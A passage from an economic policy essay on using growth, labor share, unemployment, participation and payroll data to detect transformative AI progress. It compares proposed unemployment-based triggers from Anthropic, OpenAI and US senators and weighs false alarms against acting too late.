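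The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists published estimates of AI's addition to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is from Acemoglu, who assumes that AI affects less than 5 percent of tasks within ten years, while the highest comes from a model in which AI automates most tasks within two decades.

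Both conclusions could be right, because published estimates are based on very different assumptions about AI, whereas survey respondents all considered the same scenarios. But economists could still have imagined different AI systems when they read the description of rapid progress, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI.

### What ordinary growth can show

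Anyone who expects growth of only 3.5 percent even after rapid AI progress can't treat ordinary growth as evidence that AI is weak. Suppose the economists' combined forecasts for 2030 follow bell curves, with an average of about 3.4 percent and a standard deviation of 2.0 points in the rapid scenario, and about 2.4 percent and 1.4 points in the other two scenarios together. If growth then averages 2.5 percent over the five years, the probability of the rapid scenario should fall from 14 percent to about 9 percent. Growth of 5 percent would raise it only to about a third.

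Someone who expects rapid AI progress to cause explosive growth would take five years of 2.5 percent growth as strong evidence that rapid progress had not happened. Observers therefore need to state how they expect AI to affect the economy before they use growth to judge AI progress.

The labor share is harder to reconcile with the forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expect it to fall by 3.5 points by 2030, or about 0.7 points a year. It fell by about 0.9 points in the past year, though high inflation probably explains part of that.

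### Kurzweil's forecast

Earlier forecasts of an AI boom have a poor record. In January 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that accelerating technology would let the US economy safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the US think tank FAI, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded that rate only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

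On Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling proposed a stricter test of Kurzweil's ideas, asking whether output per person would be more than five times as high by 2025, which would have required growth of 8.4 percent a year. FAI's figures imply a rise of about 60 percent, but that estimate is probably too high given how slowly income per person grew after 2007.

Kurzweil later argued that GDP misses most of the benefit of cheaper computing. A smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, though it is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the $3.1 million computer he used as a student. This may be true, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to test, because slow growth can't count against it if AI's benefits don't appear in GDP.

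More recent predictions are easier to check. FAI reports that Elon Musk forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and that an OpenAI employee known as Roon guessed that growth would exceed 5 percent in 2027. FAI fitted a simple model to quarterly growth since late 2020. Under that model, a single quarter of 10 percent annualized growth would fall outside the range that should contain 99 percent of quarters, but a quarter at 5 percent would not.

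Roon's prediction could therefore come true without showing that the trend had changed. But the model uses only about five years of data and leaves out the collapse and rebound of 2020, so its range may be too narrow.

### Proposals for triggers

Several recent proposals would tie government policy to economic data. Most use the unemployment rate, which is published monthly and much sooner than TFP or the labor share.

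In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed three tiers of government responses to rising unemployment. At about 5 percent unemployment, the government would prepare by giving people investment accounts and subsidizing the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, it would add lasting income support and possibly new taxes. Anthropic chose unemployment because it is widely understood and regularly measured, but also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income.

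OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April, includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but does not specify a measure or a level. It would also be hard to show that disruption was "AI-driven". Economists still disagree about what caused 25 years of decline in the labor share, so a trigger that required proof of AI's role could be delayed for years.

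Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would provide up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard maximum of 26. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would also offer up to 26 more weeks of support to people who retrain after losing jobs to technology, but that it has little chance of passing without Republican support. An earlier proposal has lower thresholds (Office of Senator Bennet, *UI section by section summary*, 2025).

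| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bennet (2025) | Unemployment of 5.5 percent, or a national rise of 0.5 points above its 12-month low | 13 more weeks of benefits |
| Wyden (2026) | Unemployment of 8.5 percent | Benefits for up to 52 weeks |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unemployment of about 10 percent | More unemployment insurance and retraining |
| Anthropic, third tier | Unemployment above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly new taxes |
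| OpenAI | Not specified | Cash, training and wage insurance |

Both companies have a stake in these thresholds. Anthropic discusses taxes on AI use only in its third tier, as an option to study, so the policies that could cost AI companies the most would come last. But Anthropic also says that at the second tier it would support rules to slow job losses if the rules applied to every company, and such rules could reduce its own sales.

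Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI published its ideas while facing growing competition and preparing to go public. But in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), the former Senate adviser Soribel Feliz credits the company with putting its ideas on paper. The companies' interests don't make their proposals wrong, but they are a good reason for governments to set the thresholds themselves, using official statistics.

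### What unemployment would miss

The survey shows a serious problem with relying on unemployment. In the rapid scenario, economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, so Anthropic's second tier would never begin. But labor force participation would fall to 55 percent because many people would stop looking for work, and statisticians do not count them as unemployed.

Part of that decline would come from an aging population. Economists expect participation of 59.2 percent in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, which is 4.2 points higher than in the rapid scenario. If the people who make up that difference still counted as looking for work, unemployment in the rapid scenario would be nearly 13 percent. A trigger based on the age-adjusted share of adults with jobs would detect this change.

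Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a larger effect on unemployment itself. He warned in 2025 that AI could raise it to between 10 and 20 percent within five years (cited in Karger et al.). If that happened, the second tier would begin by about 2030.

Using the labor share as a formal trigger would risk false alarms. A rule to act when it hit a record low would have been triggered in May 2026, when the cause was probably not AI. The labor share is more useful as supporting evidence, especially if labor force participation is also falling.

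### Faster data from payrolls

Payroll records can show changes in particular jobs before they affect national totals. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment and pay each month using anonymized records from the payroll company ADP. It focuses on occupations and industries exposed to AI.

The dashboard builds on a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. If those workers held 2 percent of all jobs, the decline would reduce total employment by only about 0.3 percent, which would be hard to notice in the unemployment rate.

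Early data can still mislead, because a fall in hiring may have causes other than AI. A Danish study found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Payroll data would therefore be most useful as a reason to investigate further, such as by surveying employers who have stopped hiring.

### Late action or false alarms

The United States already has a program, Extended Benefits, that automatically lengthens unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the triggers in this program, created in 1970, can act "late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Those extensions are also unreliable. According to the *UI reform plan fact sheet* (2024) from Senator Bennet's office, expanded benefits lapsed after the Great Recession while unemployment was nearly 10 percent.

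The program's standard trigger requires unemployment among insured workers to be well above its level in the previous two years, so it eventually switches off if unemployment rises and stays high. This weakness is a particular problem with AI, which could permanently reduce the demand for workers.

The two conditions in Bennet's proposal partly solve this. The 0.5-point rise would catch a sudden recession, while the 5.5 percent level would keep benefits going if unemployment stayed high. A gradual rise would still take time to register. If unemployment rose from 4 percent by 0.4 points a year, it would never be 0.5 points above its 12-month low and would take almost four years to reach 5.5 percent.

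A sensitive trigger also produces false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm's recession indicator, which uses nearly the same 0.5-point rule, signaled a recession in summer 2024, but none followed. Under Bennet's proposal, that false alarm would have given some extra weeks of benefits to people who had already been unemployed for months. Wyden's 8.5 percent threshold would avoid such mistakes, but US unemployment has reached that level only in deep recessions since the Second World War.

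The right threshold therefore depends on what happens when it is crossed. Acting makes sense if the probability of a transformation is greater than:

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act in time)

If failing to act in time would do nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, the government should act once the probability of a transformation reaches 10 percent. If the two would do equal harm, it should wait until the probability reaches 50 percent. In the earlier Bayesian example, a signal raised the probability from 10 to 25 percent. That would justify a policy if adopting it needlessly would do much less harm than delay, but not if the two would do equal harm.

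Some policies may not need a trigger. The median economist in the survey expects a retraining program to raise labor force participation by 0.5 percentage points by 2030 overall and by 1 point in the rapid scenario, so it would help even if the alarm was false. But economists expect a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 points whether or not AI progress is rapid, so introducing one in response to a false alarm would do much more harm.
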